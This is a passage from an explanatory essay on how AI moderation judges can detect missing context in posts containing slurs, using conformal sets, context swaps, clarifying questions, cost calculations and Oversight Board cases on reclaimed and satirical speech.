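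A conformal method outputs a set of possible verdicts instead of a confidence score. The builder takes posts whose correct labels are known, records the probability the judge gave each correct label, and finds the level that 90 per cent of those probabilities reach. Suppose that level is 0.3. For a new post, the judge keeps every label with a probability of at least 0.3. If p is 0.85, only "violation" remains and the judge rules. If p is 0.6, "violation" has 0.6 and "no violation" has 0.4, so both remain and the judge defers.

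Villate-Castillo, Del Ser and Sanz (2024), in *A Collaborative Content Moderation Framework for Toxicity Detection*, applied this to a small BERT-style classifier. They also trained the classifier to predict how much raters would disagree, and sent a comment to review if that disagreement might exceed a limit the moderators chose. Depending on the method, the classifier had mislabelled 35 to 42 per cent of the comments that kept both labels, so most reviews of those comments would have confirmed its prediction.

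A conformal set is appealing because it is guaranteed to contain the correct label about 90 per cent of the time, provided that new posts resemble the ones used to set the level. But that rate is an average over all posts, so a judge could meet it while getting nearly every reclaimed slur wrong, if reclaimed slurs were rare enough. The correct label here is also just the one people gave. If they labelled the student's record of abuse as an attack because they didn't know he was quoting, a set containing only "violation" counts as correct. And because the set is computed from the judge's probabilities, it misses the same cases that confidence does.

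A more direct test for a weak model is to change a post's wording without changing its meaning. Thimma Krishnaram and colleagues ran their pipeline on English posts and on versions of the same posts in mixed Tamil and English. If the pipeline chose different actions for the two versions, they sent the post to review.

With the original cut-offs, the pipeline let through 1.1 per cent of hateful mixed-language posts, flagged 10.4 per cent of harmless ones and sent 29.7 per cent of all posts to review. Deferring whenever the two actions differed let through 0.3 per cent of hateful posts and flagged 4.6 per cent of harmless ones, but sent 35.5 per cent of all posts to review. Compared with that rule, a confidence threshold flagged fewer harmless posts (3.2 per cent) but let through more hateful ones (1.6 per cent) and sent more posts to review (41.7 per cent).

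The researchers already had both versions of each post and didn't measure the cost or errors of translating one into the other, which a platform would usually have to do. The method also can't detect a missing fact, because translating "You f-words are all the same" into Tamil doesn't reveal who wrote it.

### What these signals leave out

The gay man, the stranger, the student and the cartoonist all wrote "You f-words are all the same". A judge that receives only the sentence will have the same confidence in each case, give roughly the same answers when asked again, and find the same sub-questions borderline. If it has learned that such sentences are usually attacks, it may remove the joke whichever of these signals it uses to decide when to abstain.

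Good calibration would help the judge apply the cost rule to this wording. But the judge can learn how often such posts are violations only from people who knew the facts, and raters often don't. The raters in Yadav's main dataset saw each comment without the comment it replied to, as Yue and Vance note in *"You" Is Not Toxic* (2026). A judge calibrated on their labels learns to predict how people guess when they can't see the conversation.

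Raters who lack the same context can agree and still be wrong. *Toxicity Detection can be Sensitive to the Conversational Context* includes a comment from an argument about gay marriage that none of the raters called toxic when they saw it alone. When five other raters also saw the comment it answered, three called it toxic, though the exact share means little with so few raters. A signal that perfectly predicted disagreement among the first raters would not have flagged this comment, because they all agreed.

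Measures that penalize errors can also miss such cases. Yadav treated the share of raters who called a comment toxic as the probability that it was a violation. If every rater makes the same mistake because they lack a fact, a judge that repeats it receives no penalty.

A signal can detect a problem only if the builder varies something that the problem affects.

| What the builder varies | What a change of verdict mainly suggests |
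|---|---|
| Only the randomness of the answer | A weak model |
| The wording, but not the meaning | A weak model |
| The judge's priorities | A contested case, or different defaults where a fact is missing |
| The facts surrounding the post | Missing context |

Some models point out missing facts without any of these methods, but not reliably. *MUCnoHARM@GermEval Shared Task 2026* (2026) describes an entry in a competition on detecting defamation. The first step was to decide whether a post referred to somebody it could defame, and words such as "they" often left that unclear. With one style of prompt, Gemma-4 26B produced requests for more information instead of answers. That style accounted for 648 of its 657 abstentions across all the prompts tested. Adding worked examples to the prompt made the model far more likely to give an answer, even though the posts were just as unclear. A builder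 therefore can't assume that a judge has the facts it needs just because it doesn't request more.

### Predicting which posts depend on the conversation

The research that produced the gay-marriage example also offers a signal that measures how far context shifts raters' judgments. For each of 10,000 comments, the researchers took the share of raters who called it toxic without seeing the parent comment and subtracted the share who called it toxic when they saw the parent. One reply accused somebody of "innate bigotry and racism", and 70 per cent of the raters who saw it alone called it toxic. The parent comment complained that newcomers had ruined their own country and would ruin this one. None of the raters who saw that comment called the reply toxic, so the shift was 70 percentage points.

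Showing the parent left the share unchanged for 66 per cent of comments, lowered it for 24 per cent and raised it for 10 per cent. A BERT model trained to predict the shift from the reply alone had an AUROC of 0.80 for finding comments whose shift exceeded the expected sampling error in the two groups' ratings. A reply such as "NO!!" suggests that something important came before it, even to a reader who can't see the parent.

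To test the predictor on new comments, the researchers used it to choose, from about two million, the 250 most likely to depend on their parents. New ratings showed that 99 of them (40 per cent) did, compared with 43 (17 per cent) of 250 comments chosen at random.

This makes the predictor useful for deciding where to look for context, but a poor guide to when to abstain. Even among its strongest predictions, 60 per cent of comments didn't depend on the parent by this measure. It was also trained only on the effect of parent comments, so it might miss a post that doesn't depend on a parent comment but means something different from a gay author than from a straight one. A builder could train a similar predictor for facts about the speaker, but would first need people to rate the same posts attributed to different speakers.

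### A worked context swap

In a context swap, the builder tests a post directly by attaching different facts to the same words, having the judge rule each time, and checking whether the verdict changes.

*COBRA Frames* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) describes each context by its situation, speaker and listener. "Your English is very good" can be an insult when a white man says it to a colleague who isn't white, and a sincere compliment when a language teacher says it to a student. "CAN YOU HEAR ME?" is harmless in a bad phone call but can be demeaning when a male manager says it to a female subordinate in a meeting.

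To run a swap on "You f-words are all the same", the builder writes a few contexts that fit all the information the judge has about the post, and gives each a weight equal to the share of such posts for which it is true. The figures below are invented, but the penalties are the same as before: 5 for a missed violation, 1 for a wrongful removal and 0.5 for a review.

| Context | Weight | p with this context | Best verdict | Expected cost |
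|---|---|---|---|---|
| A gay man writes it to three gay friends | 0.50 | 0.02 | Leave up | 0.10 |
| A student records what somebody shouted at him | 0.20 | 0.02 | Leave up | 0.10 |
| A stranger writes it to a gay couple | 0.30 | 0.98 | Remove | 0.02 |

The verdict changes, so the post may need context. To find out whether the missing fact is worth having, the builder first combines the three probabilities:

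0.50 × 0.02 + 0.20 × 0.02 + 0.30 × 0.98 = 0.308

Without knowing the context, the judge's cheapest verdict is to remove the post, at an expected cost of 1 − 0.308, or 0.692. If the judge knew which context was true, the average cost would be:

0.50 × 0.10 + 0.20 × 0.10 + 0.30 × 0.02 = 0.076

Knowing the context is therefore worth 0.692 − 0.076, or about 0.62. That is more than the 0.5 penalty for a review, so the judge should abstain if a reviewer can find out the context.

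The builder can also use the combined probability to check the judge. If the judge gives the sentence a p of 0.95 without any context, its score implies that the author is almost always the hostile stranger. Either the builder's weights are wrong or the judge has filled in the missing context with the worst case. In both situations, the builder shouldn't trust the judge's confidence on posts like this one.

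### Implausible contexts

The weights matter because an imaginative reader can think of an innocent context for almost any post. The post "Those f-words next door deserve a brick through their window" is almost certainly a threat, but it could be a line from a play, posted by an actor. Suppose the threat has a weight of 0.98 and a p of 0.99, and the play has a weight of 0.02 and a p of 0.02. Removing the post immediately has an expected error of about 0.03, and finding out whether there is a play would reduce that error by less than 0.02, so the judge should remove the post.

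If the builder gave both contexts equal weight, learning which one applied would seem to be worth 0.44, and the judge would ask any question with a penalty below that. The threat would go unjudged while somebody checked whether it came from a play. A simpler rule that abstained whenever any context changed the verdict would make the same mistake on nearly every post.

Zhou and colleagues took 1,000 statements from a website where people report slights and insults, and asked GPT-3.5 to write an offensive context and a harmless one for each. It wrote a harmless context for 982 of them. Three annotators then judged how offensive each statement was in both contexts, and the researchers kept only the 172 statements on which all three agreed. A language model's ability to write a harmless context for a post is therefore weak evidence that judging the post requires context.

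A builder can remove some bad contexts by asking people whether each one is plausible. When Zhou and colleagues did this with 500 contexts written for a different set of statements, at least two of three annotators called 92 per cent of them plausible. But a plausible context can still be rare. The platform's record of posts whose authors later explained them is a better source of weights, although authors who appeal are probably more likely than others to have an innocent explanation. The builder should also try a range of weights and check whether the decision to abstain changes.

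The swap should include only contexts consistent with the information the judge already has. If the f-word sentence appears under a couple's wedding photo and its author has never spoken to them, the swap should leave out the joke among friends.

### When the swap misleads

An unchanged verdict may mean that the context doesn't matter, or that the judge ignored it. Zhou and colleagues tested an early version of GPT-3.5 on their 172 statements. It flagged 99 per cent of the offensive versions but, by their accuracy figures, cleared only about 11 per cent of the harmless ones. Swapping contexts with that model would have missed most of the statements, even though people had agreed that the context reversed their meaning. A model the researchers trained on examples with contexts cleared about 46 per cent of the harmless versions.

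Newer judges can have the same problem. In *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026) measured how often extra information changed the verdicts of 13 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, that judged whether requests to chatbots were safe. Explaining slang and events from after July 2024 raised the judges' average F1 by 0.06, so they did use information about unfamiliar things. But the judges were unlikely to change a verdict when the context contradicted what they had already learned. Slurs could be particularly hard, since a model has probably learned strong associations with them.

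The opposite error is a verdict that changes for the wrong reason. Yue and Vance found that Claude Haiku 5.5 wrongly flagged 12 per cent of harmless news comments that didn't contain "you", and 51 per cent of those with four or more second-person words. A single human rater's figures were 6 and 10 per cent. The model labelled "I recommend you also read this awesome article" toxic, but not the same sentence with "they" in place of "you". This bias made deeper replies look more toxic than they were, and showing the model the parent comment increased the effect. If one context in a swap contains "he wrote this to you" and another contains "he wrote this to a friend", the pronoun might change the verdict.

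Models may also respond to different facts than people do. In *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, Sauter and Schirmer (2026) gave 22 language models moral dilemmas and varied the details. Nearly all the models changed their judgments, but the details that affected them most differed from those that affected people most. Models whose judgments matched people's on the basic dilemma were not necessarily swayed by the same details.

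Before relying on a swap, a builder can test whether the judge ignores context by running it on posts for which people have already agreed that a particular fact reverses the verdict. The builder can also swap facts that shouldn't matter, such as the day of the week, to see whether the judge changes its verdict too easily. If changing the speaker alters 12 verdicts in 100 and changing the day alters 4, roughly a third of the speaker's apparent effect may be noise. The contexts should also be similar in length and tone, and should describe everyone in the third person.

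Judging every post in several contexts multiplies the computation required. A platform could use a lightweight predictor to choose which posts to test this way, provided it also tests a random sample of the rest. Otherwise it would never learn about harmless-looking posts that the predictor misses.

The contexts in the worked example differ in several ways at once, so they can show that information is missing but not which information. The builder can find out by changing one fact at a time. If the verdict changes when the author is gay instead of straight, but not when the readers are strangers instead of friends, the judge needs information about the author. It can then abstain with a specific question instead of a general statement that it lacks context.

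## Asking for the missing context

An AI judge that knows which fact it lacks should check the parent post, the thread and any linked video or picture before it asks anyone. These usually existed before anyone questioned the post, so its author is unlikely to have invented them to defend it. If they don't settle the case, the judge can ask someone. If the answer doesn't settle it either, or never comes, the judge should hand the case over with everything it has found.

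The five posts with slurs that Meta removed in 2025 and later restored show why a judge should examine the post and local usage before asking for more context. One user, who had called themselves a Turkish equivalent of the f-word in a video, explained on appeal that they belonged to the group the word targets and had reclaimed it. But according to the Oversight Board's *Slurs in Positive Context* (2026), Meta's reasons for restoring the posts came mostly from the posts themselves. Speakers had applied the words to themselves, and one caption presented a caste name as part of a history of resistance. In another case, Meta relied on the fact that Ecuadorians often use the word affectionately. A judge that understood the videos, the caption and the local usage would have had little need to ask for more context.

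### Who can answer

The author knows the most, including whether he was quoting and what he meant. He also has the strongest reason to lie.

The person a post is aimed at knows whether the words were welcome. X's *Our approach to policy development and enforcement philosophy* points out that banter between friends can look offensive to bystanders, so in some situations X acts only on a report from the target or the target's representative. But the target can't always say what the author meant, and may never see the post. When a slur is against a whole group and addressed to no one, the platform has no single person to ask.

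A forum's volunteer moderators may know its running jokes and regular members. They can tell the judge that two users have insulted each other every Friday for years, but they know no more than the judge about a newcomer. They may also disagree with each other, as Reddit's moderators often do.

The best person to ask about "You f-words are all the same" depends on the story. Any of the three friends could confirm the joke, and the couple could say they have never met the man who wrote under their wedding photo. Only the student or someone else who was on the bus knows what happened there.

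### Choosing the question

A useful question has plausible answers that lead to different verdicts. *ClarifyDelphi* (Pyatkin, Hwang et al., 2022) trained a model to find such questions about everyday moral situations. The model is built around Delphi, an older model that rates a described action as bad, ok or good. If somebody says they offered a cup of coffee, "Who did you offer it to?" is worth asking because the answer might be a colleague or a toddler, while "When did you offer it?" is unlikely to affect the verdict.

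The training repeats five steps:

1. The model proposes a question about a situation.
2. A second model imagines two answers, one that strengthens the default judgment and one that weakens it. A filter discards answers that contradict the situation or add nothing to it.
3. A third model merges each answer with the situation into a single description.
4. Delphi judges both descriptions, giving each a probability of being bad, ok or good.
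5. The question earns a reward equal to the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the two judgments, and reinforcement learning makes questions with high rewards more likely.

The Jensen-Shannon divergence measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are:

divergence = entropy of the average judgment − average entropy of the two judgments

With entropy measured in bits, the divergence is 0 when the judgments are identical and 1 when each is certain of a different verdict.

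Before this training, the model learned from questions people had written, five for each of 6,425 situations. More than one person wrote exactly the same question in only 10 per cent of situations, so there is rarely one obvious thing to ask.

Crowdworkers then rated questions about 500 new situations, and the researchers dropped any question that at least two crowdworkers had given the lowest mark for relevance or for seeking new information. For each remaining question, the crowdworkers judged the situation and said whether they could think of one answer that would support their judgment and another that would reverse it. They could think of both for 44 per cent of ClarifyDelphi's questions, compared with 37 per cent of questions that simply asked why and 34 per cent of questions from the same kind of model without reinforcement learning.

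That is an improvement, but fewer than half of the questions passed. The raters also imagined the answers, and nobody checked them against what people in those situations would have said.

Results from a rival system in the same study show a weakness in the reward. The rival generated varied questions for each situation and kept the one with the largest divergence. The imagined answers reversed Delphi's verdict 33 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for ClarifyDelphi, but human raters could think of both kinds of answer for only 35 per cent of the rival's questions. Pyatkin and colleagues conclude that Delphi's probabilities aren't always well calibrated. If a builder chooses questions by their effect on the judge, some will be chosen only because of the judge's quirks, so people should check a sample.

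### Four questions about one post

A judge of offensive speech can use the same method with two outcomes, violation and no violation. The table below applies it to "You f-words are all the same", using the invented weights from the context swap: half of such posts are jokes among gay friends, a fifth record somebody else's abuse, and the rest are attacks by strangers. The table assumes honest answers and, for the third question, that one such post in a hundred is a line from a play. The last column gives the value of information, which is the expected reduction in decision risk.

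| Question | Answer that helps the author, and p | Answer that doesn't, and p | Divergence | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who were you talking to, and why? | "My gay friends. I'm gay too." (0.02) | "That couple. They disgust me." (0.98) | 0.86 | 0.62 |
| Are these your own words? | "No, a man shouted them at me." (0.02) | "Yes." (0.38) | 0.17 | 0.18 |
| Is this a line from a play? | "Yes." (0.02) | "No." (0.31) | 0.13 | 0.01 |
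| When did you write this? | "Last night." (0.31) | "This morning." (0.31) | 0 | 0 |

The second and third questions have similar divergences, but the second is worth about 18 times as much as the third. Divergence gives both answers equal weight, even when hardly anyone would give one of them. A builder can use divergence to draw up a shortlist and then choose by value, which accounts for how likely each answer is. If asking a question carries a penalty of 0.1, the first two are worth asking.

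ClarifyDelphi can also generate follow-up questions, but Pyatkin and colleagues stopped it after three because its merged descriptions got worse. They found that the first two questions generally brought out the most important facts.

This method depends on imagining realistic answers. Rao, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *What Makes it Ok to Set a Fire?*, trained a model to write contexts that make an action more or less acceptable, with a reason for each. For example, setting a fire is more acceptable at a barbecue and less acceptable as revenge. They generated the first contexts with GPT-3 and filtered out the bad ones with a classifier trained on human ratings. They then trained a smaller model on the rest, used it to write new contexts, and trained it again on the best and least repetitive of these.

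Human raters found 71 per cent of the final model's first-choice contexts valid, compared with 56 per cent of GPT-3's. Rao and colleagues also scored how much the contexts mattered, giving 1 for a significant change in acceptability and 0.5 for a slight one. The final model averaged 0.56 and GPT-3 0.37. The final model also beat GPT-4, but only when scored by the classifier that had selected the final model's training data, which gave the final model an advantage.

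Both projects used models that are now old, and both judged descriptions of actions instead of posts. A current model would probably generate better hypothetical answers. Dong and colleagues' newer method also relies on hypothetical answers, but they didn't test it on offensive speech. The Gemma-4 model in the defamation competition did generate questions about offensive posts, though not reliably.

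### Meta's question comes after removal

Meta already lets users supply missing context, but only when they appeal. This option came from a 2021 case about a comment with a cartoon, in which a character with a Turkish flag for a face hesitates between two buttons, one denying the Armenian genocide and the other saying the victims deserved it. Meta removed the comment as hate speech, but most members of the Oversight Board thought it condemned hatred. The Board recommended letting people indicate in an appeal that their post fell under an exception to the rule.

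Meta launched the option to add context to an appeal on Facebook in August 2023 and on Instagram that November, for appeals under any policy. Meta's *Adding Context to User Appeals* reports more than 7.3 million appeals on the two platforms from February 1 to 28, 2024. The Oversight Board's *2023 Annual Report Shows Board's Impact on Meta* (2024) reports that eight in ten people who appealed used the option. Of those, one in five said they wanted to raise awareness and one in three said their post was a joke. The Board describes these as appeals against hate speech removals, but Meta's description doesn't limit them to any policy.

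These figures measure how often people used the option, not how often it led to a better verdict. The Oversight Board's *2024 Annual Report* (2025) credits the option with limiting wrongful removals of satire and similar posts but gives no number for that effect.

The most popular answer, that the post was a joke, may be a poor one. Taken together, the figures imply nearly two million such claims in a month. Meta's rule has an exception for satire but none for jokes in general. The stranger who wrote under the wedding photo could honestly say he was joking, and his post would still break the rule. Asking who or what the joke makes fun of would give the judge more information.

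Asking only on appeal also misses many people. The student's record of abuse is already gone by the time he can explain it, and if he doesn't appeal, nobody asks him. Asking on appeal doesn't help when the judge wrongly leaves an attack up either, because its author has no removal to appeal.

Meta could ask for the missing context earlier, while the author is still online. In 2023 it began warning some people that their post was very likely to break a rule and letting them delete it and post again. According to the Board, Meta issued warnings about more than 100 million pieces of content in 12 weeks. A warning like this could include the judge's question. Some authors would delete a harmless post to avoid answering, though, and a builder should count those deletions as a drawback of asking.

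### Platform rules on unclear intent

If nobody can supply the missing fact, the written rule has to specify what happens next. Platforms differ on this and on whose explanation counts.

| Platform | What the rule allows | Where the context has to come from |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook, Instagram and Threads | Condemning, reporting, self-referential or empowering uses of slurs if the intention is clear; otherwise Meta may remove the post | The post, with a chance to add context on appeal |
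| X | Friendly or condemning uses if the context is clearly not abusive | The conversation and sometimes the target |
| YouTube | Hate speech in educational, documentary, scientific or artistic work | The images or audio of the video |
| Twitch | Some terms used affectionately or in an empowering way if the intention is clear | No particular source named |

The word "may" in Meta's policy leaves room for judgment, but Meta has been stricter under a separate policy on dangerous organisations. According to a Board decision in the legal database CYRILLA, Meta explained that it removes content by default when the author's intention is unclear. It also preferred that reviewers not infer intent, to reduce bias and inconsistency and apply its policies at scale. These are reasonable concerns about guessing intent, but they are a weaker argument against asking the author, whose answer replaces part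 of the guess.

X is more inclined to wait. X's *Abuse and Harassment* (2024) explains that its teams sometimes need to hear from the person targeted before they can act. That works well for the joke among friends, because none of them will report it, but it could leave the attack on the wedding photo up until the couple sees it and complains.

YouTube's *Hate speech policy* doesn't accept an explanation in a video's title or description because, according to YouTube, viewers are most likely to get context from the video and audio, including when another site embeds the video. A private explanation to the judge can show what the author meant, but it doesn't help viewers who hear a slur without one. On YouTube, the judge should therefore ask for an edit, such as adding narration that condemns the words.

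Other platforms could use that approach. If the student added "a man on the bus shouted this at me", he would settle the case for the judge and every other reader without telling the platform whether he is gay. The Oversight Board's *Elon Musk Satire* (2024) cites the Board's earlier recommendation that Meta tell users how to make their intent clear.

An exception is of little use if the software enforcing the rule can't apply it. Twitch's *Slurs Education Resource* describes the live-streaming site's exceptions for affectionate and empowering uses. But *Silencing Empowerment, Allowing Bigotry* (2025), an audit that sent more than 107,000 messages through Twitch's AutoMod filter, found that the filter blocked up to 89.5 per cent of harmless messages that used sensitive words to teach or empower. On some datasets it let through up to 94 per cent of hateful messages, but when the researchers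 added slurs to such messages, it removed them all. The filter seemed to respond to slurs more than to hatred, and an author's explanation would not have helped it.

### False answers

Whether asking is worthwhile depends on how often authors lie about who they are. In the earlier calculation, there was a 30 per cent chance that the joke's author wasn't gay, and the penalties were 5 for a missed violation, 1 for a wrongful removal and 0.5 for a review. Suppose asking a question adds a penalty of 0.1, everyone replies, and gay authors tell the truth. Let L be the share of non-gay authors who claim to be gay.

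If the judge believes everyone, its only mistakes are the posts it leaves up for liars:

expected cost of asking = 0.1 + 0.3 × L × 5 = 0.1 + 1.5L

| Share of out-group authors who lie (L) | Cost of asking | Cost of review | Cost of removing without asking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| 0.2 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| 0.3 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| 0.4 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
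| 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.70 |

Asking carries a smaller penalty than review only while L is below about 0.27. The formula holds until L reaches about 0.47, at which point the judge would do better to disbelieve everyone and remove all the posts. The penalty for doing so is 0.7 for removing the harmless jokes, plus 0.1 for asking a question that didn't help.

The judge could also send a reviewer only the cases in which the author claims to be gay. When L is 0.3, the penalty for this is 0.495, only slightly less than for sending every case.

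Many authors won't reply. If L is 0.1, half of each group stays silent, and the judge removes the silent authors' posts, the total penalty is 0.1 + 0.075 + 0.35, or 0.525. That is slightly worse than sending every post to review at the start. If the judge sends only the silent authors' posts to review, the total falls to 0.425.

A builder can estimate L by having reviewers investigate a random sample of claims. The builder will need to repeat the estimate, because people will learn which answer saves a post. The form of the question also matters, because a yes-or-no question such as "Do you belong to this group?" makes the useful lie obvious. When Pyatkin and colleagues collected questions, they told people to avoid yes-or-no ones, partly because these can be leading. The judge could instead ask "What were you replying to?" and look up the answer.

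### What asking costs the people who answer

The burden of 0.1 assigned to answering a question is an assumption, and it may be too low for people whose language attracts many questions. A gay man who uses the f-word with his friends every week could receive a question every week, while his straight colleagues never see one. If the burden of answering yet another is 0.4 for him, asking is better than review only while L is below about 0.07. The platform could reduce this burden by remembering, with his permission, that this group of friends jokes this way. Relying on targets has a similar drawback, since people who receive a lot of abuse would have to keep reading and reporting it.

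Some gay authors will stay silent or deny being gay because they don't want the platform to have a record of it. If a fifth of them do so, the judge will wrongly remove their jokes, adding 0.7 × 0.2, or 0.14, to the expected loss from asking. Asking then has a lower expected loss than review only if L is below about 0.17.

A platform can protect these authors by asking whether any of the rule's exceptions applies, without asking which. An author who ticks a single box covering quotation, satire and reclaimed use reveals less than one who ticks "I am gay". The platform can also delete the answer after the verdict. But vaguer answers are harder to check, so protecting privacy this way may let more lies succeed.

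Answers take time to write and to read. In *Case on a comment related to the Armenian people* (2021), its reply to the Board's recommendation that year, Meta worried that extra context would slow reviewers down and limit how many appeals they could handle. *Slurs in Positive Context* reports that Meta was still assessing whether to give priority to appeals based on an exception.

Waiting for an answer can also do harm that a later review doesn't undo. If a fifth of the harm from an error builds up during a wait, as assumed earlier, hiding the joke adds 0.14 per wait. If the author never replies and the post then waits just as long for a reviewer, the question, the review and the two waits add up to 0.88, compared with 0.70 for removing the joke immediately. The judge should therefore set a short deadline for a reply, or place the post in the review queue when it asks the question and remove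 it from the queue if the answer settles the case.

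## Handing the case to a person who can decide it

Passing a post to a human reviewer helps only if the reviewer has information the AI judge lacks, or the authority to make a choice the judge can't.

The Oversight Board's *Poem About Political Protest in Argentina* describes a review that met neither condition. In January 2025 an Instagram user posted a poem as eight images of text. The second image suggested that readers might feel unaffected by politics because they weren't gay, trans, female, retired or students, and it used slurs for the first two groups. Meta's software sent that image to a reviewer without the other seven. The reviewer removed it, and a second reviewer upheld the removal on appeal. When the Board took up the case, Meta's policy experts read all eight images, which together urged people to protest on behalf of the groups named, and restored the second image.

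Showing the reviewers the whole poem might not have been enough. Meta tells its ordinary reviewers not to infer what a speaker means, though they may consider an intention that is clear from the post itself, such as when a post explicitly denounces the use of a slur. The Oversight Board concluded that the missing images and the limits on interpretation would each have led to a wrong removal. A judge that abstains on such a post therefore needs a reviewer who can open the other images and is allowed to act on what they contain.

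### Four more removals

In the Oversight Board's *Wampum belt*, the reviewers had the context and still made the wrong decision. In August 2021, an Indigenous North American artist posted a picture of a woven shell belt. The work was about the unmarked graves found at a former residential school for Indigenous children in Canada. Its title, "Kill the Indian/ Save the Man", quoted an army officer who founded a similar school in the United States. The text of the post explained each image and said that the artist's only purpose was to raise awareness of what had happened. Two reviewers in the Asia-Pacific region each ruled that the post was hate speech. Meta later reversed them because of the artist's statement of purpose, and told the Board that a reviewer didn't need to know the history to get the case right.

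The post had reached those reviewers through a kind of deferral. Nobody had reported it, and one classifier's confidence score for a rule violation was fairly low, but another classifier predicted that the post would reach a large audience, so Meta's system sent it for human review. Until that review, the post had correctly stayed online.

Reviewers who are fluent in the language can still get the answer wrong. The Oversight Board's *Reclaiming Arabic words* (2022) concerns a post with pictures of words that people use to insult effeminate men. In the caption, written in Arabic and English, the user described being abused with one of the words and wanting to reclaim them. Five reviewers, all fluent in Arabic, considered the post in turn. The first took no action, the second removed it, the third restored it, the fourth removed it again and the fifth upheld that removal. Meta said it based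 its initial removals on the pictures of two of the words. The Board doesn't record whether the reviewers also saw the caption.

Meta restored the post because an employee noticed the removal and filled in an internal form. The Oversight Board points out that this is much less likely to happen to posts that aren't in English or that come from groups with few employees at Meta.

In the Oversight Board's *Reclaimed Term in Drag Performance*, a performer posted a video of their own show. The caption thanked colleagues and called the performer a martyr, with a form of the f-word as the adjective. Meta removed the post, though the Board doesn't say whether a person or a program made that decision. On appeal, the performer explained that they were a queer, trans drag performer. But the caption already showed the self-reference that Meta's *Reclaimed Term in Drag Performance* (2025) gives as the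 reason for restoring the post, so an AI judge that could read the caption should have ruled on the post without handing it to a person.

Facts from outside the post mattered more in the Oversight Board's *"Two buttons" meme*, the case about the cartoon on the Armenian genocide. The first two reviewers agreed that the cartoon broke a rule, but one chose the rule on hate speech and the other the rule on cruelty to victims. Facebook defended the removal, arguing that the sweating character could be either condemning the two statements or embracing them. Most Board members disagreed because people normally use this cartoon to expose a contradiction, and because of the Turkish government's official position on the genocide.

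A minority of Board members had the same information and still thought the author might be endorsing the statements. The author had explained that the comment pointed out a historical irony, but they weren't persuaded that this made the joke clear. More research probably wouldn't have resolved the disagreement. The case ended because the majority could outvote the minority and the Board could overrule Facebook.

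Meta or the Oversight Board overturned all five removals, so the cases show how human review goes wrong but not how often. In 2024 the Board asked Meta to publish its internal audits of how accurate its reviewers and automated systems are. When the Board returned to the subject in June 2026, Meta still hadn't shared the data.

### What the reviewer needs to receive

Meta could not explain why two reviewers had misjudged the belt, because its reviewers don't record their reasons. The second reviewer also didn't know that the artist had contested an earlier decision. Meta believed that telling the reviewer would bias the second review. The Oversight Board thought it might make the review more careful, and asked Meta to test this.

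Without pushing for one verdict, a judge can tell a reviewer which fact is missing and what the verdict would be under each possibility. The table shows what it might tell the reviewer if "You f-words are all the same" appeared under a photo of two men.

| Part of the handover | Example |
|---|---|
| The post as readers saw it | The sentence, the photo and the other comments |
| The missing fact | Whether the author is joking with gay friends, repeating what someone else shouted, or attacking the two men |
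| The verdict for each answer | A gay author joking with friends: leave up. A record of abuse: leave up. An attack: remove |
| What the judge has looked up | No earlier exchanges between the author and the two men; the author's last ten posts, attached; a question to the author, unanswered after an hour |
| What happens if nobody finds out | The platform's rule on unclear intent applies at 6 p.m.; the comment stays hidden until then |

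The list of searches should include the ones that found nothing, so that the reviewer doesn't repeat them. The judge should also attach the posts, because its summary may contain the misreading that made the case difficult. If the author has explained the post, the reviewer needs that explanation, but not any private details that don't affect the verdict.

The reviewer should then record which fact settled the case, where it came from and which exception applied. At the time of the belt case, Meta's reviewers marked posts only as violating or not violating. The Oversight Board learned that, as a result, Meta had no ready collection of permitted counterspeech to measure its accuracy on.

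Reviewers need more time when a handover includes more context. In Meta's *Poem About Political Protests in Argentina* (2025), the company was still assessing whether to show reviewers every image in a post. It argued that many images can be judged alone and that longer reviews could cause backlogs. One option was to show the full set only to teams that specialise in context. An AI judge that could tell when an image's meaning depends on the other images in the post would help select those cases.

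The handover should also identify which words or image are in doubt. The Oversight Board's *Post Honoring Lesbian Relationships* describes a nine-image post from September 2025. Two of the images contained a slur that the post's author was reclaiming, but Meta removed a different image, which contained no slur.

Sometimes the missing fact is part of a culture the reviewer doesn't know. *LLM-C3MOD* (2025) describes a system that looks up cultural background, adds notes to each post and has language models judge the post. People judge only the posts on which the models disagree. The paper tests the system on Korean hate speech with Indonesian and German participants. The system was 78 per cent accurate, compared with 71 per cent for GPT-4o alone, and it cut the human workload by 83.6 per cent. Because the 78 per cent combines verdicts from models and people, it doesn't show how much the notes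 helped. GPT-4o is also an old model, and a current one might need less help from notes or people.

### Choosing the reviewer

The right reviewer depends on why the judge abstained. If the missing context is whether two users are friends, a forum moderator may know, and a reviewer who can see their public exchanges may be able to find out. If informed people disagree about the gnome cartoon, the case should go to whoever can interpret the rule for the whole platform.

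While the Arabic case was open, Meta reviewed one of the words and removed it from its general Arabic slur list, but kept it on the list for the Maghreb, in north-west Africa. A fluent Arabic speaker from elsewhere might not know how people use the word in that region. After the cartoon case, the Oversight Board recommended giving reviewers access to Facebook's local teams and enough time to consult them. It also wanted Facebook to encourage reviewers to investigate further, or pass a case on, when they couldn't tell whether something was satire.

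People outside the company can also help. Charities, humanitarian agencies and human rights researchers from 113 countries report difficult cases to Meta through its "Trusted Partners" network. According to the Oversight Board's *2024 Annual Report Highlights Board's Impact in the Year of Elections* (2025), Meta resolved 81 per cent of these cases within five days in the second quarter of 2024, up from 69 per cent two years earlier. Five days may be fast enough for a dispute over a historical cartoon, but it is too slow for a reply in a live conversation.

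A reviewer from the group a slur targets will often recognise a reclaimed use that an outsider would miss. But one reviewer can't speak for the whole group. In Chance and colleagues' study, annotators from groups targeted by slurs agreed only slightly more than if they had answered at random on whether to report an author from their own group.

The make-up of the whole pool of reviewers matters too. In *Whose Judgments Count?*, Chen and Lee (2026) used ratings from 16,221 Americans on 102,463 comments from Twitter, Reddit and 4chan. They repeatedly drew simulated teams of 20 moderators from these people and let one randomly chosen member who had rated a comment decide whether to remove it. They then measured how much of the toxicity perceived by each group of users was removed.

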